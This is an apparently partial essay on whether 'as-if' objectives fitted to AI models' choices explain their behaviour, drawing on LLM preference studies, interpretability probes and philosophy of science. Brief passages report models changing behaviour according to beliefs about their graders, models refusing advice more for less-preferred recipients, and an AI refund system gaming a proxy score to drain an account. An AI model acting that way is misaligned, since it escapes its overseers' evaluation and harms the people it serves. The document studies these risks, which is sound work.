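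Zhou and Ackerman conclude that these preferences do not act as incentives. Their evidence supports this well for the quality of written work, at least in the models they tested, which did not include the strongest available.

### Advice, refusals and performance

A model's preferences predict some of its other behaviour. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested five leading models, which they do not name, on 72 possible recipients of donations. Each model chose between every pair of recipients and separately ranked 36 of them. The two methods gave nearly the same order, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.92.

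In new conversations, the models advised a user on which of two recipients to support. Their advice closely matched their own preferences, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. When a user asked how to divide $100,000, the correlations were 0.80 to 0.91. The models also refused to give advice more often when the question involved less-preferred recipients.

The effect on performance was far less consistent. The models answered yes-or-no questions about short passages and were told in the prompt that each correct answer would help the user win money for a particular recipient. Two models were slightly more accurate for recipients they preferred, two showed no relationship, and one tended to be less accurate for them. Even in the model with the strongest relationship, accuracy rose only from 88.9% for the least preferred recipients to 89.5% for the most preferred. On longer tasks that involved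 searching the web or breaking into practice computer systems, Slama and colleagues found no effect, but they ran too few trials to detect a small one.

Much of this pattern may depend on how similar the new question is to the old one. "Which of these should I donate to?" is almost the same question as "Which of these do you prefer?", and the prompt acknowledged that the decision was subjective. A model can answer both from the same associations, but to answer a reading question better for the sake of a charity, it would have to treat the answer as a means to an end. Slama and colleagues think learned associations probably explain their results. They also suggest that training models to be helpful may suppress preferences that would otherwise affect performance, in which case the preferences could matter more where that training is weaker.

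Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026), in *Motivation in Large Language Models*, report a closer link between models' self-reported motivation and their performance. They asked five older models, including GPT-4o, to rate from 0 to 100 how motivated they were to do various tasks. When models later had to choose one of two tasks and do it, the task they consistently chose had been rated 12 points higher on average than the other. Ratings also correlated with the quality of the work, at 0.33 to 0.41. Telling a model that a task was meaningless made its work worse, while attempts to motivate it helped only in some cases.

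These ratings may be forecasts of success. Models gave high ratings to explaining computer code and low ones to counting from one to a billion, which no model is likely to finish. A rating could predict performance even if the model had no wish to do either task. The forum post makes a similar point and notes that Zhou and Ackerman avoided the problem by keeping the task fixed and changing only the promised outcome.

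### Objectives fitted to behaviour in games

A fitted objective may carry over better if researchers fit it to behaviour that resembles what they want to predict. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) studies three games in which players' private interests conflict with the group's. Its utility function has terms for a player's own payoff, other players' payoffs, inequality and the environment. The paper estimates these terms together with several ways a player may fall short of maximising utility, such as acting at random, repeating its last move or failing to look ahead.

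One of these is discounting. If $\Delta U$ is the immediate change in utility and $V(s')$ is the value of the situation $s'$ that follows, an action is worth

$$Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[\Delta U(s,s') + \delta\, V(s')\big]$$

where $\delta$ is between 0 and 1. Suppose a group must collect a certain sum by the last round or risk losing everything, and one player contributes nothing in the first round. The player may be selfish, or may have a $\delta$ near 0 and so give no weight to the last round. A researcher who assumes perfect planning will mistake short-sightedness for selfishness, and will then make poor predictions about a game that lasts only one round.

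Abels and colleagues found that models fitted to one game helped to predict choices in the others. Utilities fitted to 15 standard tests of social and environmental preferences did not consistently help. The language models were playing characters throughout, with instructions about what to value, and those instructions may have carried over from game to game. But that would not explain why the standard tests did worse, because the language models played characters in those too.

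### How a change of setting limits prediction

Even a perfect maximiser can be unpredictable in a new setting. Bellot and colleagues consider an agent that has a model of the world and always chooses the best action according to that model. They assume that the agent knows exactly what each of its actions would do in the environment where it trained, and that an observer can see all its actions and their results there. The observer must then predict what the agent will do when the environment changes.

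In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, A and B. There are five equally common types of patient, two of which have good blood pressure. A works for one of those two types, and B works for both. A hospital now wants to use the AI for patients who all take a second drug that gives them good blood pressure. Nobody has seen how the treatments work on the other three types once they take the drug.

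The AI might believe that, with the drug, B works for two of those three types and A for none. It would then choose B, expecting B to help four of the five types and A to help one. Or it might believe that A works for all three and B for none. It would then choose A, expecting A to help four types and B to help two. Both beliefs fit everything that happened in training, so the observer cannot tell which choice to expect.

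The two familiar types give B a lead of one patient in five, or 0.2. The three unfamiliar types could shift this by up to 0.6 in either direction, so B's expected lead is between −0.4 and 0.8, and the observer can't be sure whether the AI would choose B. If four of the five types had already had good blood pressure, and B had the same advantage among them, the familiar types would give it a lead of 0.4. The fifth type could change that by at most 0.2, so the observer could be sure that the AI would choose B.

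Bellot and colleagues prove a general version of this condition. If the observer knows that something will change, but not how, they cannot rule out any action, however much behaviour they have seen. Seeing the agent in several environments narrows the range, as long as the agent knows the effects of its actions in each of them. The range widens if the agent pursues a stand-in for the objective that the observer measures. Suppose that when a treatment succeeds by the observer's measure, it also succeeds by the agent's at least 90% of the time. In the medical example, the observer can then conclude only that B's lead is between −0.64 and 0.82. If nothing connects the two measures, the observer can infer nothing about the choice from past behaviour.

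An as-if model can therefore have the right objective and still fail in a new setting, because it attributes the wrong beliefs to the system. In the writing competition, for example, it is unknown whether the system believes the sponsor will pay. This is also a reason to look inside the system, which might reveal beliefs that can't be determined from its behaviour.

### Maps and plans inside a language model

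Arghal and colleagues studied both GPT-OSS-20B's behaviour in grids and its internal workings. The model saw each grid as text and moved one square at a time. Rotating or reflecting the grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference to its performance. This suggests that the model was responding to the structure of the problem rather than following a habit such as heading for the top right corner. It was also drawn to a key that opened nothing, so the goal in the prompt was not the only influence on its behaviour.

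The researchers trained small classifiers, known as probes, to identify what was in each square from the model's activations, which are the numbers a network computes as it processes an input. The best probe was right about 70% to 75% of the time. Its maps were blurred and showed walls poorly, but they usually placed the model and the goal within two squares of their true positions.

Such a map lets researchers judge a move against the grid as the model apparently represented it. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, 57.9% on average were right on the decoded map. Arghal and colleagues infer that many of the model's mistakes came from a poor representation of the grid rather than a failure to pursue the goal. This is plausible, but any map with errors will make some wrong moves look right, so the figure is hard to interpret without knowing the percentage for a randomly distorted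 map. Overall, the decoded maps predicted the model's moves less well than the real grids did, averaging 82.5% against 86.9% across the grid sizes, whereas a faithful record of the model's representation should have predicted them better.

Arghal and colleagues put this down to making the probe name one square each for the goal and the model. When they allowed several candidate squares for each, the decoded maps scored higher than the real grid. But allowing more candidates also makes a move more likely to count as right, so some of the improvement was inevitable.

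Another probe predicted the model's next ten moves at once from its activations. It got the first move right 66.5% of the time using activations from after the model had reasoned about the problem, compared with 41.5% using those from before. The earlier activations gave better predictions of long sequences, but the probe still got the first five moves all right only 7.3% of the time. Random guessing would get all five right about 0.1% of the time, but that is easy to beat because a path through a grid often continues in the same direction.

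Neither kind of probe shows that the model represents the goal as something to reach, because a model that only had to describe the grid would also need to track the goal square's position. Arghal and colleagues therefore replaced the model's activations with those from a grid where the goal or the model was in a different place. The model's choice of move changed only when they replaced the activations in every layer, either where the model read the grid or just before it gave its answer. Replacing a single layer's activations at the places where the probes had found the map had no effect. Replacing every layer's activations where the model reads the grid is much like showing it another grid, so the experiment does not show which part of the model, if any, holds the objective.

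### Recognising a goal from how a network was trained

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, made an early attempt to detect goal-directedness in general, without first naming a goal. Every policy is optimal for some reward, so they asked whether a policy looks more like one that someone obtained by choosing a reward and optimising for it, or like one picked at random. Their measure is the ratio of the two probabilities:

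$$G(\pi) = \frac{P(\pi \mid \text{optimised for a random reward})}{P(\pi \mid \text{picked at random})}$$

If both origins are equally likely beforehand, a classifier can estimate the ratio from examples of each. If the classifier assigns a policy an 80% probability of coming from optimisation, the policy scores 0.8/0.2 = 4. In small artificial environments, the most useful clue was how often a policy stayed in place. Optimised policies stayed in place less often and reached more of the environment.

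Xu and Rivera could not sample policies this way for language models, so they instead trained copies of Meta's LLaMA-2-7B on mathematics problems. Some copies learned from every word fragment in a solution and others from only one. Learning from one fragment was meant to resemble receiving a rare reward, which forces an agent to plan ahead. A classifier learned to distinguish the two kinds of copy from their activations. It then correctly ordered copies trained on a different set of problems by how many fragments they had learned from, placing those that had learned from ten between the other two kinds.

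What the classifier had learned carried over to new data. But a copy that learns from one fragment per problem also receives much less training than one that learns from all of them, so the classifier may have detected how much training had changed the model. Xu and Rivera call their evidence preliminary and acknowledge there is no agreed standard of goal-directedness to check it against.

Rajcic and Søgaard criticise this approach in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two simple tasks that involved sorting points into two groups. They then tested whether a second classifier could identify each network's task from its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Neither a linear nor a non-linear classifier did better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goals are not directly encoded in a network.

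If the two tasks called for different answers, the weights must still have contained information about which task each network had learned. One could tell the networks apart by testing each on points from both tasks. But the classifier had no way to read that information from the weights. In a network with a middle layer, exchanging two units along with their connections changes the list of weights but not what the network does. Networks that start from different random weights can therefore do the same job with very different numbers. Xu and Rivera's copies all started from the same model, and Arghal and colleagues studied only one, so similar information was likely to be in similar places for their probes to find. Sorting points is also very different from pursuing a goal, because the network doesn't choose actions based on their predicted effects.

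### What finding or not finding a goal inside would show

Different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour or mental state, which philosophers call multiple realisability. The two programs that play noughts and crosses identically, one by looking ahead and the other by using a table, are a simple example. Rajcic and Søgaard point out that a single system may also have several ways of pursuing the same goal. A probe that detects a goal in one model may therefore miss it in another model, or in the same model on a different task. Failing to find a goal is weak evidence that a system has none, unless the researcher has shown that the method detects goals in similar systems known to have them.

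A system may also pursue something without representing it as a goal. Rajcic and Søgaard cite research on mice in which brain cells tracked how far the animal had progressed through a task, whatever the task's goal. A language model could likewise track what remains to be done, and reliably finish, without storing a description of the finished state. Modelling it as if its objective were to finish would predict its behaviour well, but a search for that objective inside the language model would fail.

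Finding a representation is stronger evidence, provided that changing it changes the behaviour in the way the objective predicts. If researchers edited the goal's position in the model's activations and the model then walked to the new square, that would be much stronger evidence than being able to read the position. Højmark and colleagues did something comparable without editing activations directly when they changed what models believed about their graders and saw the models' behaviour change.

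An agent's surroundings may partly determine what its goal is. Rajcic and Søgaard imagine a mouse that seeks out cheese but is aware only of looking for something yellow. As long as cheese is the only yellow thing around, "it is after cheese" predicts everything the mouse does, although nothing in its head stands for cheese. They take this as a reason to doubt that internal evidence can settle what an agent's goal is. But internal evidence could settle a good deal in this case. A researcher who found only "yellow" in the mouse's head would predict that it would run to a yellow block and ignore a white cheese, and could test this by putting both in a maze.

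## Do as-if models explain behaviour or only describe it?

Suppose someone asks why the heating came on last night and is told that the thermostat behaves as if it wanted the room at 65 degrees. That would have been enough to predict the event. A sceptic will say that it doesn't explain why the event happened, for the following reasons:

1. To explain a piece of behaviour, one has to cite what produced it.
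2. Someone who uses an as-if model either denies that an optimiser produced the behaviour or takes no position on the matter.
3. So an as-if model does not explain the behaviour.

Philosophers of science widely accept some version of the requirement that an explanation cite what produced the behaviour, as Rice (2013) describes in *Moving Beyond Causes*. A falling barometer lets a sailor predict a storm but doesn't explain it, because the barometer doesn't cause the storm. Among these philosophers, Michael Strevens holds that a model cannot explain an event if it misrepresents the causes that made a difference to it.

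Lehtinen argues for a similar reason that an as-if claim never explains behaviour by itself. He calls an assumption accurate if it describes behaviour correctly, and realistic if it is based on the behaviour's actual causes. An as-if claim can be accurate but is never realistic on its own, though he adds that it can help someone formulate a realistic assumption. So an as-if model might be part of an explanation if something else identifies the causes.

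### Leaves that seem to seek the sun

In a 1953 essay, Friedman argued that it is a mistake to demand realistic assumptions. As an example, he proposed that the leaves on a tree are arranged as if each one were trying to get as much sunlight as possible, given where its neighbours are, and as if it knew the relevant physics and could move at once to any free spot. The hypothesis correctly predicts that leaves will usually be denser on the south side of a tree, but less so if something shades that side. Leaves do not deliberate, but Friedman did not count this against the hypothesis, because it is only about how densely they grow.

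Friedman judged a theory by whether it predicts the things it is meant to cover better than its rivals do. He held that an important theory must have false assumptions, because it explains a lot with a little by leaving out nearly everything. The sunlight hypothesis, for example, replaces an endless list of separate rules for trees in open fields, trees in forests on northern slopes, and so on. He also dismissed attempts to test the theory of the firm by asking businessmen how they set prices, comparing this to asking eighty-year-olds why they have lived so long.

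Friedman's second account of the leaves was that sunlight helps them grow, so there are more of them where there is more sun, even though no leaf seeks anything. He preferred this account only because it belongs to a more general theory that has survived more tests, and did not count its realism in its favour.

The two accounts give different predictions if a new wall shades one side of the tree in midsummer. If the leaves could move at once, they would be back in the sun by evening, but if they only grow better in the light, they will stay where they are and the tree will fill out on its sunny side over the following seasons. Friedman admitted that he did not know exactly when the sunlight hypothesis holds, but he thought that the leaves' imaginary abilities would play no part in specifying when it does. The wall example suggests that those abilities do matter, because the prediction fails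 exactly where it depends on the leaves being able to move.

Friedman pointed out that a hypothesis can succeed for one purpose and fail for another. For example, an economist who assumes that firms seek monopoly profits might correctly predict which industries will adopt a certain pricing system. It doesn't follow that a prosecutor will find letters in which the firms conspired to adopt it.

Readers still disagree about what Friedman was claiming. Mäki, in *Unrealistic assumptions and unnecessary confusions*, describes the essay as a pool of ambiguous and inconsistent ingredients that can be assembled into several positions, and he assembles a realist one. Behavioural economists, who build psychological findings into their models, have tended to reject the whole approach. Colin Camerer and George Loewenstein hold that the ultimate test of a theory is how accurately it identifies the actual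 causes of behaviour. Friedman's leaf example is consistent with their view, because economy and predictive success are good reasons to use the sunlight hypothesis, but the explanation of why the leaves are where they are comes from the account of growth.

### Selection without foresight

Competition can make firms look as if they were optimising, as growth does for the leaves. Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, imagines thousands of travellers who leave Chicago by roads picked at random. Only one road has petrol stations. An economist who knows which one can predict where people will still be driving later, even though none of the travellers knew. If the petrol then moves to another road, the pattern of traffic changes even though no one changes route.

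He applies the same reasoning to wages. Suppose wages rise and every employer truthfully says they have not adjusted their workforce. Firms that already used less labour per unit of capital now have a cost advantage and are more likely to survive. The average surviving firm therefore uses less labour than the average firm did before, as it would if firms had tried to minimise their costs. Someone who relied on interviews would conclude that the theory was wrong.

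One defence of as-if models as explanations accepts that explaining behaviour means citing its causes. An economist can say that firms behave as if they minimised costs without believing that they try to. The economist can still hold that the description fits because competition favours firms with low costs. Competition is then the cause of the pattern, and the as-if model identifies what competition selects for.

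However, the reply explains less than it may appear to. Competition explains why the surviving firms have low costs, but not how any one firm achieved this. Similarly, an orchestra's auditions explain why all its members can play, but an explanation of why a particular violinist can play would have to mention years of lessons.

Alchian also describes limits on what competition can achieve. To survive, a firm must make a profit, but not the largest possible one, and it only has to do better than its actual competitors. Competition can select only from what firms try. A firm that improves by trial and error may get stuck, like a short-sighted grasshopper on a heap of rocks that climbs to the top of one rock and never finds the top of the heap. If conditions keep changing, a firm cannot tell whether its last change was an improvement.

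Firms may also survive by luck. Alchian borrows an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which a million pairs of Parisians toss coins, and each pair stops once both players have won the same number of tosses. At one toss a second for eight hours a day, about a hundred pairs would still be playing after ten years. A firm may likewise last a century by chance, and judging how likely that is requires knowing how many firms started.

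According to *One analogy can hide another* (2009), evolutionary economists value Alchian's paper for reviving their approach, while mainstream economists value it as a defence of the assumption that firms maximise profit. The limits Alchian describes fit the evolutionary reading better. They give more support to the claim that surviving firms behave as if they wanted to avoid losses than to the claim that they behave as if they wanted the highest possible profit.

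Biologists use selection in a similar way, but often with precise numbers. Rice describes how G. A. Parker tried to explain why dung flies mate for 36 minutes on average. When a female mates with two males, the second fertilises about 80% of the eggs. A male therefore guards the female for a while after mating, and then searches for another. Searching and guarding take 156 minutes on average. If a male mates for $c$ minutes, he fertilises a number of eggs $g(c)$, which rises with $c$ but more and more slowly. Over many rounds, the most successful males will be those whose $c$ maximises

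$$\frac{g(c)}{156 + c}$$

At the best value of $c$, one more minute of mating adds as many eggs as an average minute of the whole cycle. Parker's measurements give a best value of 41 minutes, fairly close to how long the flies actually mate.

Rice stresses that showing a mating time of 41 minutes to be best does not explain why flies come close to it. The biologist also needs reasons to expect evolution to favour the best strategy. In Parker's case, males that fertilise eggs faster must leave more descendants, and other influences must not interfere. The model removes those influences by assuming perfect inheritance and an infinite population, which rules out chance. Both assumptions are false, but they do not undermine the explanation if chance and imperfect inheritance had little effect on mating times.

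### When training plays the part of selection

Training can play this role for an AI system, and in one respect it explains more than competition between firms does. Competition removes some firms and keeps others, whereas training usually adjusts the numbers inside a single neural network, step by step, to improve its score. Training can therefore help explain why a particular model behaves as it does, as well as why models of that kind are in use.

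Buchanan and Foster's last experiment, in which they trained a language model to match a utility function chosen in advance, is a clear case of an as-if model explaining behaviour. We can fairly explain why the trained model turns down a risky portfolio by saying that training adjusted it until its choices matched a utility function that ranks the safe portfolio higher. The utility function belongs in the explanation because it was the standard used in training.

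The utilities that Mazeika and colleagues fitted to GPT-4o are different, because nobody has shown that any part of its training rewarded valuing a Japanese life above an American one. That preference may be a side effect of learning to predict text and then learning to be a helpful assistant. Similarly, the redness of blood is a side effect of the substance that carries oxygen, and did not itself help animals survive. The full history of GPT-4o's training may well explain its answers about lives, but the fitted utility would then be one of the things explained.

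Training also cannot explain why a system has one objective rather than another that would have earned the same reward. In the mazes where every door was red, for example, reaching something red would have earned the same reward as reaching a door. The grasshopper's problem applies too, because a program that learns from reward can only learn from what it tries and may settle into a habit that is merely better than nearby alternatives.

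Circumstances must also stay much the same. If the petrol moves to another road, travellers who keep to the old one run out. Similarly, a released model's poor choices in unfamiliar situations go uncorrected unless somebody notices them and retrains the model. An explanation that cites training is therefore strongest for tasks like those the model trained on, and weakens as tasks become less similar.

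### Outcomes that many histories would have reached

In *Equilibrium explanation*, Sober (1983) challenges the sceptic's assumption that explaining an outcome requires citing what actually produced it. His main example is the biologist R. A. Fisher's argument about why many species have roughly equal numbers of males and females.

Suppose a generation of 40 males and 60 females has 120 young. Each of the young has one father and one mother, so the males average three offspring each and the females two. Parents who tend to have sons will therefore have more grandchildren. If their offspring inherit this tendency, males will become more common. If there were 60 males and 40 females, parents who tend to have daughters would have the advantage. *What Is Evolutionary Theory?* explains that the population will reach equal numbers and stay there under Fisher's assumptions, which include random mating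 and differences between parents in the mix of sons and daughters they produce.

Someone who gives this explanation does not need to know whether the population began with too many males or too few, or which births and deaths brought it into balance, because the population would have reached the same balance by many different routes. Sober concludes that the explanation is not causal. It also doesn't require the balance to maximise anything for the population as a whole, which might well grow faster with more females.

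Skow replies that examples of this kind confuse two levels. In his view, the events that led to the balance are the reasons why the sexes are balanced, while Fisher's argument gives the reason why those events had that effect. Rice sides with Sober and adds that a model that accurately represented the causes would often explain less, since the outcome did not depend on the details. Who is right may not matter much for an as-if model, because both sides can accept that someone who knew every birth and death but not Fisher's argument would fail to understand something important about the balance.

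The thermostat is similar. One could explain why a room is at about 65 degrees at midnight by listing every draught since the afternoon and every time the heating came on. It is more helpful to know that the thermostat turns the heating on whenever the room is colder than 65 and off when it is warmer, so the room would have been close to 65 whether or not somebody had opened a window at ten. Saying that the thermostat behaves as if it wanted 65 degrees conveys this briefly to a listener who also knows that the heating is powerful enough. The tree responds in a similar way, but more slowly. If it loses a branch in a storm, new growth will eventually use the light that the branch used to block.

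When a language model is in use, no similar process keeps its choices in line with its fitted utility. If the model picks a horse although its fitted utility favours a kayak, nothing pushes its next choice back towards the kayak. Buchanan and Foster's training procedure did correct the model whenever its odds differed from the target. For most fitted utilities, then, an equilibrium explanation would have to show that training tends to produce the same utilities from many different starting points. Wang and colleagues found considerable agreement between models from different companies, which might suggest this, but the companies may also have used similar text and methods.

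### What would change the behaviour

The philosopher James Woodward and other interventionists hold that an explanation must show how the outcome would have differed under other conditions. A falling barometer fails this test as an explanation of a storm, because pushing its needle down would not cause one.

Parker's model of the dung flies does much better. Suppose the number of eggs follows the curve $1 - e^{-kc}$, where $c$ is the mating time and $k$ is chosen so that the optimum is 41 minutes. If the flies needed twice as long for searching and guarding, the best mating time would rise to about 50 minutes. The model explains why 41 minutes is best partly because it predicts how the optimum would change under different conditions. But it predicts what selection would produce over many generations, not how long a particular fly would mate tomorrow if it had trouble finding a female.

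The as-if model of the thermostat also makes some correct predictions. If someone turns the dial to 70, the device will behave as if it wanted 70 degrees. If someone opens a window, the heating will run for longer. The model wrongly predicts what happens if someone holds a candle under the device, whereas an engineer who knows about the metal strip gets all three right. The as-if explanation works for a smaller range of changes than the engineer's, but these include most of the changes a person living in the house would make.

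A gardener who cuts down a neighbouring tree can use the sunlight hypothesis to predict where the leaves will be in a few years. But the gardener can't change the objective that the hypothesis assigns to a leaf, so there is no way to test what the same leaf would do if it "wanted" something else. The hypothesis is therefore useful for predicting how light affects foliage, but it doesn't show what goes on inside a leaf.

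List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, asks when a system's own mental states explain what it does. On his account, a mental state is the cause that makes the difference to an action if the person would not have acted that way without it, and would still have done so if they had been in that state in other, similar circumstances. For example, a committee member raises her arm because she intends to vote yes. She would have kept her arm down without that intention, and would still have raised it at another meeting if she had the same intention there.

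When a person raises her arm to vote yes, her intention explains the movement better than the exact state of her brain cells does, because she would probably still have formed that intention and raised her arm if a few cells had fired slightly differently. List argues that the same can hold for an AI system, so its goals may explain its actions better than its low-level workings do. This is a good answer to a sceptic who says that only the numbers in the network really produce the behaviour. But it works only if the system actually has a state that plays the role of a goal, and an as-if model doesn't establish that.

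Fitted utilities get mixed results on these tests. If researchers know the utilities of a kayak, a horse and $10, they can usually predict what a language model will choose when the $10 replaces the horse. But Wang and colleagues found that changing the order of the options can change the choice even though the utilities stay the same. Zhou and Ackerman changed the task to a writing competition, and the utilities did not predict how well the models wrote.

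These experiments change the options or the setting, but none changes the utility itself while leaving the rest of the model alone. Mazeika and colleagues could read a model's utilities from its internal states, but altering them would be a better test, as with the goal square in the grid. If researchers raised the kayak's value in those states, the model should rate the kayak higher against the horse, the $10 and everything else. Without such evidence, saying "it chose the kayak because the kayak has the higher utility" mainly means that this choice fits with the others.

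### What economists mean by a preference

Economists and philosophers of economics have argued about the same question for people. If someone is said to choose tea because she prefers it, her preference may be a cause of the choice or only a restatement of it.

Daniel Hausman argues that preferences are mental states. On his view, a person compares the options in every respect that matters to her, and this comparison and her beliefs together cause her choice. The beliefs are essential. If a diner orders beetroot soup instead of salad, thinking that the soup is tomato, her choice doesn't show that she prefers beetroot soup to salad.

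Economists who define preferences by choices seem unable to account for such a mistake. Johanna Thoma defends them, conceding only that the options must be described using the chooser's beliefs, so that the diner chose "soup that I take to be tomato". Preferences between options described in this way can still be patterns of choice. On this view, preferences are little more than a record of choices, and saying that the diner chose the soup because she preferred it places the choice in a larger pattern.

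Francesco Guala argues, against both views, that preferences are dispositions, like fragility, though they depend on the chooser's beliefs and quite different mechanisms can underlie them. Saying that a glass broke because it was fragile is informative even to someone who knows nothing about glass, because it implies that an ordinary knock was enough. Explaining a choice by a preference would be about as informative. Wang and colleagues use "preference" in much this way for language models.

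Franz Dietrich and Christian List argue that we should provisionally accept the existence of whatever our best theories refer to. They conclude that we should treat preferences and beliefs as real mental states, because the best theories of economic choice include them. The economist Ivan Moscati replies that there is no single best theory. Several equally respectable theories explain choices by incompatible states, such as preferences, rules of thumb or emotions, so anyone who accepted all of these theories would contradict themselves.

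Moscati also argues that economists' newer models are as-if models. Behavioural economists modified expected utility theory so that people judge gains and losses from a reference point and misjudge probabilities, and they often present this as a truer picture of the mind. Moscati objects that the modified models need calculations that hardly anyone performs. Advocates of heuristics, or rules of thumb, object that these models still have people maximising something, and propose short rules instead. One well-known rule requires people to work out a fraction of the largest prize and check whether two probabilities differ by more than ten percentage points, but people do not notice themselves doing this. Experiments also show that people pay attention to middling prizes, which the rule ignores. Some rules are simple enough for anyone to follow, such as choosing the lottery whose worst prize is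 best, but they account for relatively few of the choices people make.

Moscati does not mean this as a criticism. He thinks a model can explain choices by describing a mechanism that produces them, even if the mechanism is fictional. Such a description helps economists organise what they know, work out how a change in preferences would change choices, and repair a theory that has failed. If someone insists that only true accounts explain, he is willing to call his own accounts "stories" rather than explanations, so his dispute with the sceptic is partly about the word "explanation".

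His reasons apply less well to AI systems. Few people multiply a dozen utilities by a dozen probabilities before choosing a lottery, but a computer can easily do so, and some programs are written to. Researchers can therefore sometimes find out whether a model describes the actual process inside a program. Relying on a fictional mechanism is also riskier when people intend to alter the system. An engineer who believes that a language model uses a table of utilities may try to fix its behaviour by changing a value, which will fail if there is no such table.

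### Patterns and interpreters

Some philosophers doubt that having a goal differs sharply from behaving as if one had it. In "Real Patterns" (1991), Dennett argued that a pattern is real if it lets us describe the data more briefly than by listing every item. His main example was the Game of Life, in which simple rules turn the squares of a grid on and off. Certain groups of squares, called gliders, keep their shape and drift across the grid. Gliders are not part of the rules, but anyone who looks for them can quickly make predictions that would otherwise take a huge number of steps. Dennett thought that beliefs and desires are patterns of this kind, and that we see them by taking the intentional stance.

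Fitted utilities do well by Dennett's standard. The 500 outcomes that Mazeika and colleagues used can form 124,750 pairs, and their model predicts most of the choices from about 1,000 numbers, a mean and a variance for each outcome. It therefore captures a real regularity instead of relabelling each choice as a separate goal. But the standard allows a real pattern to contain errors and two observers to find different patterns in the same data, so it doesn't settle which of two conflicting descriptions to rely on.

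Interpretationists go further and hold that having beliefs and desires consists in behaving in a way that a good interpreter would explain by attributing them. Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman have used this approach to ask what ChatGPT wants. David Chalmers more cautiously suggests saying that a system has "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires" if its behaviour can be interpreted as showing beliefs and desires. A quasi-desire is close to an as-if objective, because the term leaves aside whether the system has desires in the full sense.

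List starts from Dennett's intentional stance but thinks it makes agency depend too much on the observer. He treats the success of an explanation as evidence of agency, not as what makes something an agent. If the best explanation of a system describes it as an agent that chooses between options, that is evidence that it is one, just as the success of theories of gravity is evidence that gravity exists. On his account, such a system has free will if it also controls its actions through its own goals and beliefs.

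This does not make everything an agent. List notes that we can explain a thermostat mechanically, and a chess computer by a rule that maps each position to the next, so we don't need to treat either as a choosing agent. But if an AI system is so complex that nobody can explain it in practice without mentioning goals, he thinks we have the same reason to call it an agent as we do for people.

The chess computer is a difficult case for this test. As List acknowledges in a footnote, if one can only state the rule by saying "make the move that scores best on this objective", one is still relying on the objective. Another difficulty is that the test depends on what people can do in practice. If researchers learned to explain a language model's choices in detail without mentioning goals, the case for calling it an agent would weaken by List's test, although the model itself had not changed. Because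 he is a realist, List can reply that evidence often changes when its subject does not. That reply would not help someone who thinks that being an agent consists in being explicable in this way.

### A machine that looks everything up

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a machine to challenge the view that behaving intelligently is enough to be intelligent. Its programmers list every sensible conversation of up to, say, an hour. When a person types something, the machine finds a conversation on the list that begins the same way as the one so far, and gives the next line. It would talk as sensibly as its programmers, but Block said it would have the intelligence of a toaster.

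The machine is a vast version of the noughts-and-crosses program that looks up its moves. An interpreter who knew only its behaviour would attribute beliefs and desires to it, such as beliefs about the weather and a wish to be polite, and would predict its replies well. If Block is right that it has no such states, something can behave exactly as if it had beliefs and desires without having them.

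Nobody could build Block's machine. If there were 1,000 sensible things to say at each of 20 turns, the list would need $10^{60}$ conversations, while the Earth contains only about $10^{50}$ atoms. Dennett and others have therefore objected that any machine that could hold such conversations would have to produce its replies in some way that needs less storage. This is a fair point about evidence, since a language model has far fewer parameters than there are possible conversations and so cannot store them all. But the objection doesn't show that the other method involves goals. And Block's claim was about what intelligence is, which an impossible machine can still illustrate.

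Block's machine also helps show what an objective inside a system would add to an explanation. A programmer can make the noughts-and-crosses program that looks ahead lose on purpose by reversing its objective, which changes all its moves to suit. To make the program with the table lose, the programmer must replace the entries for many separate positions. The goal of winning explains the first program's moves together because they all depend on one thing that the programmer could change. To explain the second program's moves, we have to look to whoever filled in the table.

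### Goal-directedness as the thing to be explained

If an as-if model identifies a pattern in what a system does, one can treat that pattern as what needs explaining. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* draws on a paper by Jonathan Hill and colleagues (2025), *Mistakes in action*, which argues that an animal's goal-directedness consists in a normative pattern of action, one by which its actions can be judged correct or mistaken. What causes the pattern is then a separate question, whereas on the usual view an animal's behaviour is goal-directed because a goal causes it.

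Their distinction is useful for language models. When GPT-OSS-20B walked towards a key that opened nothing, the researchers counted this as a wrong move because the model's task was to reach the goal square, and most of its behaviour was consistent with that task. They could judge this without knowing how the model chose its moves. But the sceptic is right that if a goal is only a pattern, it would be wrong to add that the goal caused the other moves.

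Keeping description separate from explanation also prevents researchers from ending the search for causes too soon when they have a good description. Two models might walk towards the useless key equally often, one because it had learned to associate keys with progress, and the other because it was planning for a locked door it expected. The same as-if objective could fit both, but removing the expectation of a door would change only the second model's behaviour.

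## What follows for safety and legal responsibility when no intention is attributed

A company that lets an AI system issue refunds needs to know how much money the system might give away. It can estimate this with an as-if model that predicts the system's behaviour, whatever goes on inside the system, and then set a limit. A court deciding whether to punish someone usually has to consider what that person knew and wanted, and a successful prediction of behaviour doesn't settle that. Many conclusions about AI systems fall between these two cases, and it isn't always obvious which ones depend on the system being an intentional maximiser.

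### Harm without hostility

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that an AI system needs neither hatred nor consciousness to cause serious harm. It only has to select actions by a criterion that leaves out something people care about. Suppose the company scores its refund system on how many complaints it closes per hour. Refunding everyone, including fraudsters, closes the most complaints, so a system that optimises the score will drain the account without any wish to hurt the company.

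Let $G_S(\pi)$ be the value of a policy $\pi$ by the specified criterion and $G_H(\pi)$ its value by the standards people hold. The difference is harmless if $G_S$ is just $G_H$ in other units, because the same policies score highest on both. It matters when a policy that maximises $G_S$ is unacceptable to people.

Sienicki and Sienicki prove that if $G_S$ and $G_H$ differ by at most $\varepsilon$ for every available policy, the policy that maximises $G_S$ is at most $2\varepsilon$ worse, by human standards, than the best one. With an error of at most 1 point, for example, $G_S$ may overrate the chosen policy by 1 and underrate the best policy by 1, so the loss is at most 2. But developers can usually check a criterion only against behaviour they have seen. The error may be much larger for a policy nobody has tried, such as refunding everyone, and optimisation can select that policy.

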